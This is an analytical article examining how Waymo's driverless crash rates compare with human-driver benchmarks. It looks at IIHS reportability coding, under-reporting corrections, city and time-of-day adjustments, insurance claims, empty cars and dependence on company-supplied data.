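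They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted "maybe" as "yes", so they classed 22 percent of the crashes as reportable. Their question covers both the legal threshold and people's tendency not to report crashes that exceed it.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Its cars had 372 of the 736 crashes while operating without a human driver, and 64 of those were reportable:

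64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

Both rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 vehicles in such crashes per million miles. Using the 1.9 figure as a benchmark for a fleet of driverless cars would understate the human rate by over 40 percent.

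### Results by city

The last column of the table shows intervals calculated from Waymo's crash counts, treating the human rates as exact.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
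| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes and says almost nothing about whether Waymo's cars are safer there.

The smaller difference between Waymo and human crash rates in San Francisco probably reflects gaps in the human data, since California's police data seem to lack many property-damage-only crashes. The researchers applied the same "reasonable person" standard everywhere, so they may have counted more minor crashes as reportable than San Francisco drivers and police actually report. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city was about three-quarters lower than the human rate, but this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

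The mileage for human drivers is another source of error. Federal figures show mileage rising 29 percent in San Francisco and falling 18 percent in Phoenix from 2023 to 2024, while the number of crashes hardly changed in either city. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage. If San Francisco's 2023 human crash rate were the benchmark, Waymo's crash rate there would be 43 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 35 percent lower.

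The combined figure is more robust. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles changes the overall difference only from 68 to 67 percent.

### How the choice of crashes changes the result

The third row of the next table is the published IIHS result. The other rows are calculated from the same paper's tables. The scaled-up human rate also uses Blincoe and colleagues' estimate that 53.2 percent of US crashes are missing from police reports.

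| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo rate | Human crashes counted | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | Police-reported | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| All 372 | 7.4 | Scaled up for under-reporting | 8.7 | 14% lower |
| 64 coded "yes" or "maybe" | 1.28 | Police-reported | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| 25 coded "yes" | 0.50 | Police-reported | 4.06 | 88% lower |
| 64 coded "yes" or "maybe" | 1.28 | Scaled up for under-reporting | 8.7 | 85% lower |

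The first row compares every Waymo crash, including minor scrapes, with only the reported crashes of human drivers, so it can't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous. The second row is fairer, but Waymo's count still includes contacts too slight to appear in any estimate of human crashes.

The last row corrects for under-reporting twice. Screening removes the Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported, and scaling up adds the human crashes that nobody reported. Either correction alone makes the two sides more comparable, but applying both removes minor crashes from one side and adds them to the other. A developer who starts from the IIHS count of 64 should therefore use the police-reported human rate without scaling it up.

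### How much the coding could be wrong

The IIHS result depends on how the researchers judged short narratives that the companies wrote and sometimes partly redacted. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo's count would reach that number only if the researchers were wrong to reject 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes that they coded "no".

Teoh and colleagues checked their codes against signs of police involvement in the federal data, such as a note that an agency was investigating. The data showed police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes coded "no", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 68 percent of those coded "yes". The researchers conclude that they probably overestimated how many crashes reached the police.

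That conclusion seems doubtful, because the "no" group is large. The percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable. If the same percentages held for Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, about 83 would have involved the police, or about 1.7 per million miles, which is still 59 percent below the human rate. Police may also take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one, and they don't file a report for every crash they attend.

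As a further check in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. The model answered "yes" or "maybe" for 26.8 percent of the crashes selected to match the IIHS sample, compared with 21.6 percent in the IIHS study. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would make its rate 61 percent lower than the human rate instead of 68 percent lower.

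The model's answer changed in about 18 percent of cases when Jang edited narratives in ways that should not have mattered under the written rules. In 18 percent of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the model's answer was "no" because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by using the separate airbag field, but human readers can't account for other facts that a company leaves out.

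Tows are also a misleading measure of crash severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, but 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies may tow a car because it can no longer drive itself, even when the damage is slight. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash will overstate the severity of driverless crashes.

### Counting only more severe crashes

Another approach is to count only outcomes that are hard to overlook and need little interpretation, as Waymo does on its safety website. The table shows Waymo's results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

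| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Benchmark scaled up for under-reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Yes, assuming 32% are missing |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | No |

Waymo counts all its crashes with an alleged injury, including those that a person might not report, so scaling up the injury benchmark for under-reporting does not correct for it twice. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the difference 74 percent. The correction is a national average, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit each city.

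Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes the police miss, so Waymo does not adjust that benchmark for under-reporting. If the police miss some, the true difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is larger than 82 percent. The airbag figures also don't depend on injury coding.

The serious-injury result has two weaknesses, though it looks the most impressive. It rests on only about 3 Waymo crashes, a number implied by the published figures, against 58 expected. The comparison also counts human and Waymo crashes differently. A human crash counts if police coded anyone's injury A or K. For a Waymo crash to count, the company's federal report must also have called the injury serious or fatal, because Waymo requests police reports only for those crashes. Waymo's count would therefore miss a crash that the company rated moderate but police coded A. This could plausibly happen, since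 police often give code A to people with lesser injuries.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result.

### The comparisons Waymo dropped

Waymo removed two broader comparisons in 2025. In June it dropped its comparison of police-reported crashes from its website, citing gaps in California's data, but kept it available for download. In September it ended its comparison of all crashes with any property damage or injury, which it had already described as its least trustworthy benchmark. Under the amended federal order, whether a minor crash counts can depend on which vehicle hit the other, and no data on human drivers follow the same rule.

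Both reasons are sound, but the police-reported comparison had also been less favorable to Waymo. Jang cites an earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent lower than the human rate and its rate of injury crashes was 80 percent lower. A reader who sees only the newer website might therefore assume the reduction in minor crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

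### Insurance claims

Using liability claims avoids the need for police data. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that worked with Waymo on the research, compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion human-driven miles. The driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims per mile. Waymo reports reductions of 86 and 90 percent when the comparison is limited to newer human-driven cars, which have more safety features.

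These percentages are based on few claims. CleanTechnica (2025) reported 9 property-damage claims and 2 bodily-injury claims for Waymo's cars. With only two, the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent.

Liability claims also measure something different from crash counts. Electrek (2024) explains that the researchers used claims as a proxy for at-fault collisions. If another driver runs into a stopped Waymo car, the crash counts in the IIHS study but would not normally lead to a liability claim against Waymo. A car that stopped abruptly and unnecessarily could therefore have few claims but many crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, and the second difference was not statistically significant.

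### Matching where and when people drive

Human crash rates vary so much by place that a national benchmark can be badly wrong for a particular city. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. The national average was about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. Across 50 urban areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways.

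Crash risk also varies within a city. Since October 2024, Waymo has divided each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there. Its cars spend more time in dense areas with more crashes, so the adjustment raised the human benchmarks. Waymo reports that, with data through July 2024, the benchmarks rose by 18 percent for airbag crashes, 22 percent for police-reported crashes and 29 percent for injury crashes.

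Without the under-reporting correction, Waymo's benchmarks are about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles for Phoenix and 1.7 for Los Angeles, nearly the same as in the IIHS study. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is about 4.6 and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Much of this gap is probably because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

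Human crash rates also vary with the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined 2023 crash records with traffic data from the company Inrix for the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates on surface streets were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the crash outcome.

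About 1.5 percent of human mileage falls in those hours, but the share for Waymo's cars is about four times as high. People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average human crash rate. Compared with that adjusted rate, Waymo's rate over 127 million miles was 82 percent lower for injury crashes, 86 percent lower for airbag crashes and 90 percent lower for serious or fatal injuries. Without the adjustment for place and hour, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 69 to 75 percent.

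Some adjustment is clearly justified, but its size depends on the traffic data. If human drivers did 2 percent of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m. instead of 1.5 percent, their crash rate in those hours would be a quarter lower than estimated. People also seem to report a smaller share of their crashes late at night, which would make the estimated human crash rates for those hours too low.

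Waymo calculates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same miles, and that 53 percent of the reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Many of the human drivers who crash at those hours are drunk or tired. The results therefore suggest that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but not that they are safer than a sober, rested driver. Researchers can't test that because they don't know how many miles sober drivers travel.

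### Empty cars

Human-driven cars always have at least one person inside who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty car caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo car. If the empty cars had carried people and had the same share of such crashes as the occupied cars, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Even if all 29 were injury crashes, the rate would be about 0.58 per million miles, roughly 60 percent below the human rate. The published reduction, which leaves out the unknown outcomes, was 81 percent.

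In a set of 167 driverless crashes, Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that caused injuries. This estimate is rough, because cars carrying passengers may use different roads, at different times, than cars driving to their next pickup. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

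Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the claim. A city that wants to know how many people get hurt per mile can count the absence of occupants as a benefit, although extra empty trips would add traffic and offset some of that benefit. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one needs a comparison of occupied cars only.

### Dependence on company data

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, and no federal rule requires it to publish the mileage. But to explain the IIHS result, a mileage error would have to be very large. The cars would need to have driven less than a third of the published distance for their crash rate to match the human rate.

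Driverless cars and human drivers can be compared without mileage data by counting how often each hits other vehicles and how often other vehicles hit them. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This agrees with the low rate of rear-ending in the IIHS study, but it doesn't give an overall crash rate. It could also make the driverless cars look safer than they are if abrupt braking leads other drivers to hit them more often.

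Most of the research also comes from people with a connection to Waymo. Scanlon and Kusano work there, and Waymo collaborated on the Swiss Re study. The IIHS study is more independent, although Teoh and Kidd have written a checklist with Waymo staff for this kind of research. Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. But they can't independently check the mileage or recover details missing from the narratives.

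None of these results can be extended to driverless cars in general. IIHS judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes, or 37 percent, to be reportable, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. But IIHS had no comparable mileage from which to calculate a crash rate for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023.
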